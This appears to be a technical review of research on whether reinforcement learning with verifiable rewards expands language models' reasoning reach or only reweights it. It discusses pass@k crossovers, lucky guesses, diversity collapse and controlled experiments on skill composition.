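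In this example, extra attempts help the base model because it has some chance of solving every problem. They don't help the trained model, because training has left it with a fifth of the problems that it can no longer solve at all. The reweighting formula for ideal reward training cannot produce that result, since it raises the success rate on every problem that the base model sometimes solves. If the curves cross, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as the small number of attempts in each training step or the use of the same weights for all problems.

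### The base model catches up

The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school arithmetic to AIME 2024. They sampled 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the hardest. The base and trained models received the same prompt, without worked examples.

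With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models were ahead, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and passed them. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two especially strong RLVR models, Oat-Zero and DAPO, started with leads of up to nearly 30 points but lost them as k increased. The same pattern appeared in coding and in mathematics problems with images, although the starting models in those tests had already received some post-training.

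They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, using six RLVR algorithms. One was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tested the trained models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
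|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the two models scored nearly the same at k = 256. Across the six algorithms, pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and on MATH-500 all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model. The clear decline came with longer training. These runs are better evidence that RLVR adds little reach than that it always reduces reach.

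Yue and colleagues tried several remedies. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of eight during training helped slightly. Adding a small KL penalty, which should keep a model close to its base, barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the loss, so reduced randomness doesn't fully explain it.

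They also listed the problems that each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On part of a coding benchmark, the trained model gained one problem and lost four. These lists are too short to support firm conclusions. If gains and losses were equally likely, the four changes on AIME would all go the same way one time in eight.

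To check whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions, the researchers measured their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when the model gives the text's tokens high probabilities. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the more typical of the base model's own. However, this check covered only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model, and it has the same weakness as base rank. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.001 would make a 1,000-token solution almost impossible to sample, yet if every other token had a probability of 1, the perplexity would be only 1.07, close to the minimum of 1.

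The comparison with distillation is stronger evidence, because it shows that the test can detect an increase in the range of problems a model can solve. In distillation, a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled model scored well above the base model at every number of samples k, while an RLVR model trained from the same base did not. But R1 had learned to reason partly through RLVR, so the contrast shows the value of importing solutions from a stronger model rather than a general limit on what rewards can do.

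Yue and colleagues were more cautious in their NeurIPS conference talk than in their paper. The paper describes trained models as bounded by their base models, but in the talk they reported that current RLVR rarely expands the boundary and that very few problems are solvable only after training. A preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a near-frontier model trained purely by RLVR, gave the same result. They suggested ways to overcome the limit, including better exploration, rewards for intermediate steps, and training data at the edge of a model's ability, where it might learn to combine skills it already has.

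### Lucky guesses

A correct final answer does not prove that the model solved the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would draw the correct answer at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. It would appear to solve about 19 of the 30 problems, or about seven with 256 guesses.

Models do not guess uniformly, and many of their attempts are not guesses, so the 64% figure illustrates the risk but can't be subtracted as a correction. But guessing helps the base model more than the trained one. If the base model's wrong answers are scattered, each attempt gives it a new chance to hit the right answer, while a trained model that repeats the same wrong answer gains nothing from more attempts. RLVR could therefore lower pass@1,024 just by removing lucky guesses.

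Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was getting answers right by luck. This is unlikely in coding, where a program has to pass every test. For AIME 2024, they asked the base model for answers without any reasoning and removed the problems it got right only occasionally, which left 18 of the 30. The curves still followed a similar pattern. They then read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had answered seven of these. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. The trained model had answered six, four of them with a sound solution. On grade-school problems with equally low success rates, the base model had a sound solution to 24 out of 25 and the trained model to 23 out of 25.

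Checking by hand is unreliable. The paper prints two base model solutions as examples of correct reasoning, but one contains two arithmetic errors. In a problem about the possessions of 900 residents of a town, the model added 195, 367, 562 and 900 and got 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracted 437 and 468 and got 1,119, which is the right result for 2,024 but not for 1,924. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is correct.

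*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the check in the score. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct. The estimator is the same, except that c is now the number of attempts that pass both checks. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each one three times.

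They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, DAPO stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the solutions. On one 2024 problem, the base model assumed that a rhombus was a square and still reached the correct answer, 480.

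The advantage was not universal. On MATH-500 and another contest set, the base model could solve most problems with sound reasoning when given enough attempts, and DAPO showed no improvement on Minerva. Further RLVR in mathematics brought no clear gain at large k, even by the stricter measure, for a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. In coding, two RLVR models outperformed that same distilled model, and one kept a consistent lead up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had seen starting models catch up in coding, so the outcome seems to depend on the training recipe as well as the subject.

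The judge's mistakes could distort the measured gap in either direction. If it accepts flawed solutions, the gap narrows, because the base model produces more of them. If it rejects sound solutions because they are short or untidy, the gap becomes too wide. Wen and colleagues checked for wrongful rejections by reading cases in which the base model had a few correct answers but no approved reasoning, and they agreed with the judge. They also acknowledge that the trained model may just have learned to write solutions in which this judge finds no errors.

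They attribute the improvement to sound reasoning reaching the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts reason soundly, and that sound attempts get the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. Of every 100 attempts, 18 earn a reward through sound reasoning and eight through luck. Sound reasoning makes up a fifth of the attempts but 69% of the rewarded ones, so rewarding only the answer still favours sound reasoning. But it doesn't eliminate the lucky attempts. After 400 training steps in the researchers' own DAPO run, the judge still rejected the reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers to a typical training question that the model had mastered.

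This mechanism is reweighting, which needs no new form of reasoning. But on problems where the DAPO-trained model found a sound solution and the base model found none in 1,024 attempts, the gain counts as acquisition for that sampling budget.

Wen and colleagues also ran a version of the control that Li and Liu propose. SFT on the base model's own correct answers reduced guessing somewhat, while SFT on DAPO's answers to the same questions nearly reproduced DAPO's performance. One round of filtering was therefore not enough to teach the base model what DAPO had learned, but many rounds might be, because RLVR is itself a long series of sampling and filtering steps.

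### What an average hides

Suppose a base model solves 70 of 100 problems within 256 attempts and the trained model solves 65. Training may have lost five problems and gained none, or lost 25 and gained 20, and pass@256 would be the same either way. This average is enough for choosing which model to sample 256 times, and a fall in it shows that losses outnumbered gains. But the claim that RLVR adds no abilities requires that there were no gains, which the average cannot show. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) therefore treats a crossing as evidence of how training moved probability between problems, not as an absolute ceiling set by the base model.

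In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which problems a model solved before and after training. They use "diversity collapse" for the common pattern in which pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 competition problems. Before and after training, they sampled 256 answers to each of 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The base model solved 711 of them at least once. The trained model solved 38 of the 265 that the base model had missed, but never solved 152 of the 711, so the share of problems solved at least once fell by 11.7 percentage points.

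Some of these changes are noise. A problem with an unchanged success rate of 0.2% has about a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Across two sets of 256 attempts, it would look newly solved 24% of the time and newly lost 24% of the time. A sound comparison therefore requires the number of correct answers in the set that had any.

| Correct answers on the successful side | Newly solved | Newly lost |
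|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

If the success rate had not changed, five correct answers would all fall in the later sample only 3% of the time. Ten would do so less than once in 1,000 times, and one newly solved problem reached that level. But the comparison covers hundreds of problems, so a few unlikely splits should occur by chance. The evidence for losses is therefore much stronger than for lasting gains.

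Gains were more common early in training. After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems that the base model had failed, and at least one of six checkpoints solved 134 of the 265. Repeated testing inflates the second figure, since each checkpoint gets another 256 attempts at problems that are nearly impossible for the model. A useful control would be to sample the unchanged base model just as often and count how many of the 265 problems it solves.

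### How training loses problems

Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. GRPO and similar methods typically sample only eight or 16 answers per problem at each step. If one answer in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which implies a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵ short of 1. Further training on the problem can make each attempt more likely to succeed but can barely raise pass@256, and it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already produces most often.

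During the training run, the share of training problems that the model solved on at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have kept nearly all the gain in pass@1 and avoided much of the loss in pass@256.

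Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls the crossing of the pass@k curves "pass@k inversion" and expects the lost problems to be boundary problems, which the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. At a 1% success rate, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time. GRPO compares answers only within a group, so it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. Training on other problems still changes the shared weights, and the model may lose the rare correct solution before sampling it often enough to learn from it.

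In Zhou's simplified model, training makes the solutions to each problem either all correct or all incorrect. For a problem that starts with a 1% success rate, the all-correct outcome raises pass@1 by 99 points but pass@256 by only eight. The all-incorrect outcome lowers pass@1 by one point and pass@256 by 92. A few all-incorrect outcomes therefore barely affect pass@1 but largely determine pass@256, as happened in the invented benchmark with the 80% ceiling.

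Zhou's reported measurements fit this account but support it only weakly. The scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal at k = 1 and k = 256, so they can hardly count as an independent replication. The tables are also inconsistent, listing about 201 lost problems across all categories but 654 among boundary problems alone. The argument about small groups doesn't depend on these numbers because it follows from the arithmetic of sampling.

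If training on solved problems causes the damage, training only on failures should avoid it. Yuan and colleagues tested this by updating the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, whereas training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256. Unlike GRPO, their method penalizes every wrong answer when the whole group is wrong, so the model learns to avoid its usual mistakes without training on a correct solution.

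This result shows that reward training need not shrink reach, but it is less clear that the training created new competence. A model can fail a problem eight times even when the problem is within its reach. If it has a 99% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, it will still fail eight in a row 87% of the time. Penalizing a model's usual wrong answers also makes its answers more varied, which improves its chances of a lucky guess. The scoring was lenient too, since it accepted a response if any of the expressions the model marked as a final answer was correct. A reasoning check like that of Wen and colleagues would help separate better solutions from more varied guesses.

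Yuan and colleagues turned the idea into a practical method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those the model solves at least half the time. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's, while pass@1 rose by 9 to 13 points. The evidence that the method preserves old solutions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it finds new ones, and all of these results come from single training runs.

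### Adding a few solutions from a teacher

A model cannot learn what a correct solution looks like from failures alone. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each model on a teacher model's solutions to between 20 and 43 training problems that it could barely solve or could not solve at all. They identified such problems by sampling the model up to 256 times on each training problem. After fine-tuning, they ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, then repeated the process with the new model, for three rounds in all.

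The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each problem once for each model that failed it, the starting models left 538 cases unsolved. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before, leaving 350 unsolved. Gains outnumbered losses by almost six to one, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more losses than gains after standard RLVR.

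The title credits reinforcement learning, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from the teacher's. The comparison includes neither a model that received the teacher's solutions without the reward training nor one that trained on the same selected problems without the teacher. The model may have acquired new methods from a few dozen solutions, and GRPO's rewards may then have elicited those methods more reliably. The solutions may also have taught it a more useful format.

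The starting models may also have been able to solve some of the 538 cases. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model that fails all 256 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used to judge AIME solutions, scored 0% on AIME 2024 at k = 1 and only 16.7% at k = 256. A capable model could score that badly if its answers were cut off or if the checker could not find them, and training that fixed either problem would appear to expand the range of problems the model could solve.

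## Training on tasks whose ingredients are known

Sampling a base model many times measures what it can do but doesn't explain why. A problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts may closely resemble one in its training data, and a problem it never solves may differ from a familiar one only in format. Since most developers don't publish their training data, researchers usually have to guess the reason. They can instead control what a model is trained on. They teach it some component skills without any practice at combining them, apply post-training, and test whether it can then combine them.

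Some researchers add invented skills to an existing model, skills so arbitrary that they cannot have appeared in its original data. Others train a small model from scratch on data they chose themselves. Adding skills takes less compute and works with larger models, but the original training may already have taught the model how to combine skills in general.

### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels or deleting repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first saw a function's code and worked out its result for a given string. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining text,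 about 116,000 examples in all, so that the model had to remember what each function did. Training a model on its own answers that passed a check is called rejection fine-tuning (RFT).

In the second stage, the model received only function names. A Level 2 problem nests two functions, as in func_2(func_16(x)); a Level 3 problem nests three, and so on. The training compositions used one set of functions and the test compositions used another, so memorizing particular pairs could not help.

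Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on problems that combine two functions (Level 2) and near zero from Level 3 upwards. When training included Level 2 problems, the model reached about 30% at Level 3 and 15% at Level 4, though it had never trained on more than two functions at once. It therefore needed practice combining two functions to improve on longer combinations.

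Reinforcement learning also outperformed several rounds of RFT on the same Level 2 problems. It reached 64% accuracy at Level 2 and 27% at Level 3, while RFT reached only 15% at Level 2 and never more than 2.6% at Level 3. This repeated filtering is close to the control that Li and Liu propose.

The trained model also made different mistakes. Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the answers to Level 3 problems. Before reinforcement learning on Level 2, the model ignored the nesting altogether in more than half of the answers and misread it in most of the rest. Afterward, it never ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was misapplying a single function.

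Some of this ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses the four arithmetic operations to combine given integers into a target number. A model that had learned the basic skills of both tasks solved about 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on compositions of string functions raised this to 35%, without any reward training on Countdown. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had learned to compose string functions but had no basic training in Countdown failed completely.

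The experiment withheld combinations of these particular functions, but Llama's original training presumably included a great deal of code with nested calls. The starting model already solved many Level 2 problems when it had enough attempts, so reinforcement learning at that level had successes to reinforce. Its further gains are clearest at higher levels. At Level 5, the trained model's lead grew from four percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. On Levels 1 and 2, the lead shrank with more attempts, as it had in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues.

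### When the model never completes a combination

Qu used simpler operations to test what happens when those initial successes are missing. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 52814, F gives 28145, and G then gives 58145. In the opposite order, G gives 82814, and F then gives 28148. Each test problem combined two to four operations, including at least one of each.

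Qu gave versions of three small models different supervised training, then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. Some versions learned only F, some learned F and G separately, and some also saw 100 or 300 examples of combinations. An attempt was rewarded only if every intermediate string and the final string were correct. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded on 150 new combinations, before and after reinforcement learning.

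| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

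The fourth row is the most informative. All three models performed F and G almost perfectly when asked for one at a time, but none completed any test combination in 64 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, two still scored zero, while Gemma succeeded 48% of the time.

The training records suggest why. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, it had about a 64% chance of failing all 9,600 attempts on the test problems, so its score of zero on the test is compatible with the six training successes. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because Qu found the count after seeing the result and gives it only for Gemma. To predict whether rewards will work, researchers should count successes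 on the training problems themselves.

A few demonstrations changed the outcome for the other two models. With 100 examples of combinations, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 6.4% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 45.2% afterwards. Its pass@64 also rose, from 18% to 48%, so training did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve. With 300 examples, the same model had a pass@64 of 89% before reinforcement learning, which mostly improved its accuracy on single attempts.

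The third row shows that testing components separately can miss a skill. These models saw G only inside combinations and scored about zero when asked to perform it alone, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions, which rewards then reinforced. Qu scores a model's component skills by its weakest one, so this measure grouped these models with models that could not perform G. Learning G separately still helped, since the same 300 examples brought Qwen3-1.7B to 75% when it already knew G and to 0.3% when it did not. But Qu accepts that the experiments have not shown that scores on separate components improve predictions beyond those based on complete solutions.

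### Handoff curves

For a task with several steps, researchers can test the base model on partly completed solutions as well as on the whole task and its isolated components. They give the model the first t steps of a verified solution and measure how often it finishes correctly. Qu calls the plot of these success rates against t a handoff curve. If H(t) is the success rate after t supplied steps, the composition gap at t is H(t) − H(0), the improvement over working unaided.

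Plotting the model's success rate against the number of steps supplied can show where the difficulty lies. Suppose a solution has four steps, and the model carries out each one correctly 95% of the time once it has chosen the right operation. If it has only a 10% chance of choosing correctly at each step, its success rate is about 0.008% unaided, 0.09% with the first step supplied, 0.9% with two and 9.5% with three. If only the first choice is hard and the model always gets the others right, its success rate is about 8% unaided and 86% with the first step supplied.

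Unlike a base-rank test, a handoff curve requires the model to finish the solution. It can still mislead, because supplying steps leaves fewer chances for error. On a four-step problem, a model that always chooses the right operation but executes one step in ten incorrectly would improve from 66% accuracy unaided to 90% after three supplied steps, even though it has no trouble with composition. Qu therefore suggests comparing different kinds of help. If naming the next operation helps much more than supplying the current intermediate result, the model's problem is choosing what to do. Qu proposes these curves as a diagnostic but does not plot them for the F and G models.

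### Why similar experiments disagree

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) describe their conclusion as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic modulo 11 with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers, then posed chains of problems in which each answer fed into the next. If the supervised examples included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the separate problems.

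Part of the disagreement may come from where the reward training started. Krishnamurthy and colleagues rewarded only chains of three to five problems, so a model that had never linked two had to link at least three to receive any reward. Yuan and colleagues began with two functions, which their larger starting model could sometimes combine. On this reading, both results agree with Qu's finding that reinforcement learning can extend a combination only if the model already completes it occasionally.

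*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) provides a more direct comparison because it varies the starting point within one task. Models trained on chains of four string functions by reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy, even with a budget of 80 million tokens. After a supervised warm-up on compositions, accuracy was about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half that token budget.

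Practising skills separately is often not enough in mathematics either. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of problems designed to test generalization, reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the models could not solve problems that needed two skills together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of composed problems in the training, and their own model trained on single functions failed in the same way.

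The choice of examples can matter more than their number. Ma and Anand (2026) point out in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* that a single operation can replace many apparent combinations. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally, for example, has the same effect as a half-turn, so a model can learn such examples without learning to combine anything. Recolouring a grid and rotating it, by contrast, has no one-step equivalent among the 119 operations they used. The input and output grids shown to the model also have to be ones that no simpler program fits.

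When the training examples met both conditions, Qwen3-8B solved 18.3% of new two-step tasks at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). The rate was 0.6% when one operation could replace the two-step programs, and 6.9% when the programs needed both steps but the grids were carelessly chosen. Reinforcement learning after supervised training on single operations alone produced no combinations. After supervised training on suitable combinations, it raised pass@64 by only 2.1 percentage points and made no difference at 256 attempts or more. Tasks with three or four steps did not improve. Ma and Anand conclude that supervised training limits the number of steps a model can combine, which conflicts with the gains at greater depths in the string experiments. Some of the conflict could arise because their tasks require the model to search for a program that fits the examples, while the string problems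 state which functions to apply and in what order.

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) varied the component skills as well as the training method. They invented biographies, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on some of the facts, and supplied others in the prompt. One skill was answering from memory, the other was answering from the prompt, and the combined task required both. For example, a prompt might name a magazine's new editor, and the question might ask for the occupation of that editor's business partner, which the model had to remember.

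A model trained with supervision on the combined task reached 90% accuracy on familiar chains of relations, 76% on new arrangements of familiar relations, and only 18% on chains that included a relation it had never seen in a question. A model trained with supervision on the two separate skills reached 35%, 28% and 24%. Reinforcement learning on the combined task then improved the second model far more than the first, and the second model did better on unfamiliar relations at every data mix the researchers tried. Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalize well.

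These results are strong evidence that both skills matter, but the model trained on separate skills started out answering about a third of familiar combined questions. Its training on each skill had included chains of two to five relations, so it could already follow a chain. It had to learn to switch between memory and the prompt while following one.

### When a reward favours the right step

Even when complete solutions do occur, a reward for the final answer need not reinforce the steps that led to it. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analysed this mathematically. In their model, the skills are fixed, and training only changes which skill the model selects at each step. They define the task-advantage ratio of a skill at a given step as

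P(correct answer | the model selects the skill) / P(correct answer | it selects another).

Reward training makes the skill more likely at that step if the ratio is above one, and less likely if it is below one.

Suppose the right first step leads to a correct answer 20% of the time, and any other first step does so 1% of the time. The ratio is 20, and training reinforces the right step. Now suppose a weaker model usually gets the later steps wrong, so the right first step leads to a correct answer only 1% of the time, while a crude guess is correct 2% of the time. The ratio is one half, and training pushes the model towards guessing. The same problem can therefore be learnable for one base model and not for another, even if both have all the necessary skills.

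Barzilai and colleagues prove that when the right steps have a sufficient advantage throughout, the number of training rounds needed grows only with the square of the solution's length. Without such an advantage, it can grow exponentially. Their analysis assumes that training keeps sampling each problem until it finds a correct answer, so it leaves out the obstacle that stopped two of Qu's three models. It also assumes that training cannot change the skills themselves, so it cannot show whether real training does.

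### Which combinations are hard

Most of these experiments measure difficulty by the number of steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, show that the arrangement of the steps also matters. They trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers and described each solution as a tree showing which operations feed into which. This let them separate length generalization from compositional generalization, which earlier studies had often mixed. Length generalization is solving larger puzzles than those in training, and compositional generalization is producing an unfamiliar arrangement of operations at a familiar size.

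The models did both. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 68% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% of those with six. To test for new arrangements, the researchers removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with all four-number extensions of that form. The trained model still learned to use these forms, first in the smaller puzzles and then in the larger ones. Reinforcement learning had mainly taught it when they were useful. The base model could already write such expressions but very rarely used them where they solved the puzzle, even when the researchers sampled it 512 times as heavily as in training.

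Four-number puzzles were easiest when each side of the solution's last operation used two numbers. When that operation was a division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time with two numbers on each side, 77% with three on the left, and 61% with three on the right, as in A/(B − C/D). To write that expression from left to right, the model must write "A/" before it has worked out the divisor. The gap was smaller for the largest model, but division with three numbers on the right was still its hardest form, at 80%.

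A model could get a high average score on Countdown puzzles by learning little more than addition and subtraction, because the usual way of generating the puzzles favors those operations. It produces A + B + C + D in 120 equivalent ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one. It then discards many results that fall outside a fixed range, which removes more multiplications and divisions. Park and colleagues corrected for this by choosing the pattern before the numbers.

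### Choosing the pre-training data

When researchers add invented skills to an existing model, most of its earlier training data remains unknown. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, removed that uncertainty by training models of 150 million and one billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and published sets of worked solutions. The solutions in TinyGSM are short programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 are programs in a different format, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. These formats are easy to recognize, so the researchers could see which dataset each answer resembled.

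Reinforcement learning on grade-school arithmetic problems soon made the models answer mostly in one format. In one 150-million-parameter model, 62% of answers initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% used the TinyGSM format. After one pass through the training problems, nearly all used TinyGSM, the more accurate format. Overall accuracy rose most during this switch. In another run, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell towards the end of training, a loss of variety also seen in larger models.

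Reinforcement learning did not always select the most accurate format. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pre-training data, the base model's mix of formats hardly changed, and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. Yet reinforcement learning now settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and accuracy fell. Ideal reweighting cannot produce such a fall, just as it cannot make pass@k curves cross. The selected format also depended on model size, and a billion-parameter model trained on all three sets came to answer mostly in ordinary language, which it had initially used least.

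Zhao and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can amplify one pattern from pre-training. But they withheld no skill from pre-training, so their experiment could not have shown reinforcement learning teaching a new one. A model that had seen only TinyGSM also improved, so the gain did not come entirely from choosing a format. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a more flexible kind of selection. They taught a model to solve equations both forwards and backwards, then used reinforcement learning to train it to use each method on the problems that suited it. Accuracy on longer problems rose from 47% to 96%. Models taught only the forward method improved only from 57% to 58%.

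In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch, saved copies at different stages of pre-training, and applied reinforcement learning, SFT, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning to each copy. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that reinforcement learning alone substantially improved reasoning after only a quarter of pre-training. They also found that, on harder problems, including suitable data in pre-training helped reinforcement learning more than using a larger model did.

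Their results also bear on the dispute over pass@k. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the saved copies improved both single-attempt accuracy and success over many attempts. After SFT, according to Qu's summary, it tended to concentrate the model's answers instead. Whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve may therefore depend on the training just before it. Many current base models, including Olmo 3, have already been trained on instructions and worked solutions, so comparisons that start from them may more closely resemble the case after SFT.

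Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used artificial reasoning problems to control pre-training, mid-training (a middle stage like the one Olmo 3 went through) and reinforcement learning. They found that rewards helped most on problems that were challenging but still within reach. According to *The RL Training Recipe*, a summary of the paper in the newsletter Machine Learning at Scale, a new context had to make up at least about 1% of the pre-training data before reinforcement learning could build on it, and adding mid-training beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on unfamiliar tasks.

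The paper also recommends rewarding intermediate steps, which others have proposed for problems where complete solutions are rare. *Reproduction logbook* (2026), an entry in a challenge in which AI agents check published papers, confirmed five of the paper's claims but not this one. On hard, unfamiliar problems, step rewards reduced the use of shortcuts from 46% to 38% or 25%, depending on the version, but pass@128 fell from 42.8% to 3.1% or 0.7%. An automated check is limited evidence, but these figures come from the paper's own released results.

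### Watching a new shortcut appear

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, so they knew its pre-training history and could check every step of its answers. For example, if one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", the model could reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". Its training data contained only single applications of a rule, never the shortcut from "bae" directly to "a".

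Reinforcement learning then rewarded answers that ended in the right symbol. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems in the ordinary step-by-step way. In 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 17.5% of the test problems and none at the two hardest levels. The trained model solved many more within 16 attempts, with the largest gains late in training. It first became better at single steps and later began to use valid shortcuts, which overtook single steps after about 12,500 training rounds. It also reused shortcuts it had found earlier, so the gains did not depend on a new lucky guess each time.

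RFT also produced shortcuts, but more of them were invalid, and the arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. Take a group of G answers, n of them correct. If a certain step appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones, GRPO pushes its probability in the direction of

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

If four of 16 answers are correct, and an invalid step appears in two of the correct answers and nine of the wrong ones, that step scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. GRPO therefore makes it less likely. RFT discards the wrong answers and trains the model to copy the correct ones, including the two that contain the invalid step. This difference may help explain why RFT did so poorly on string compositions.

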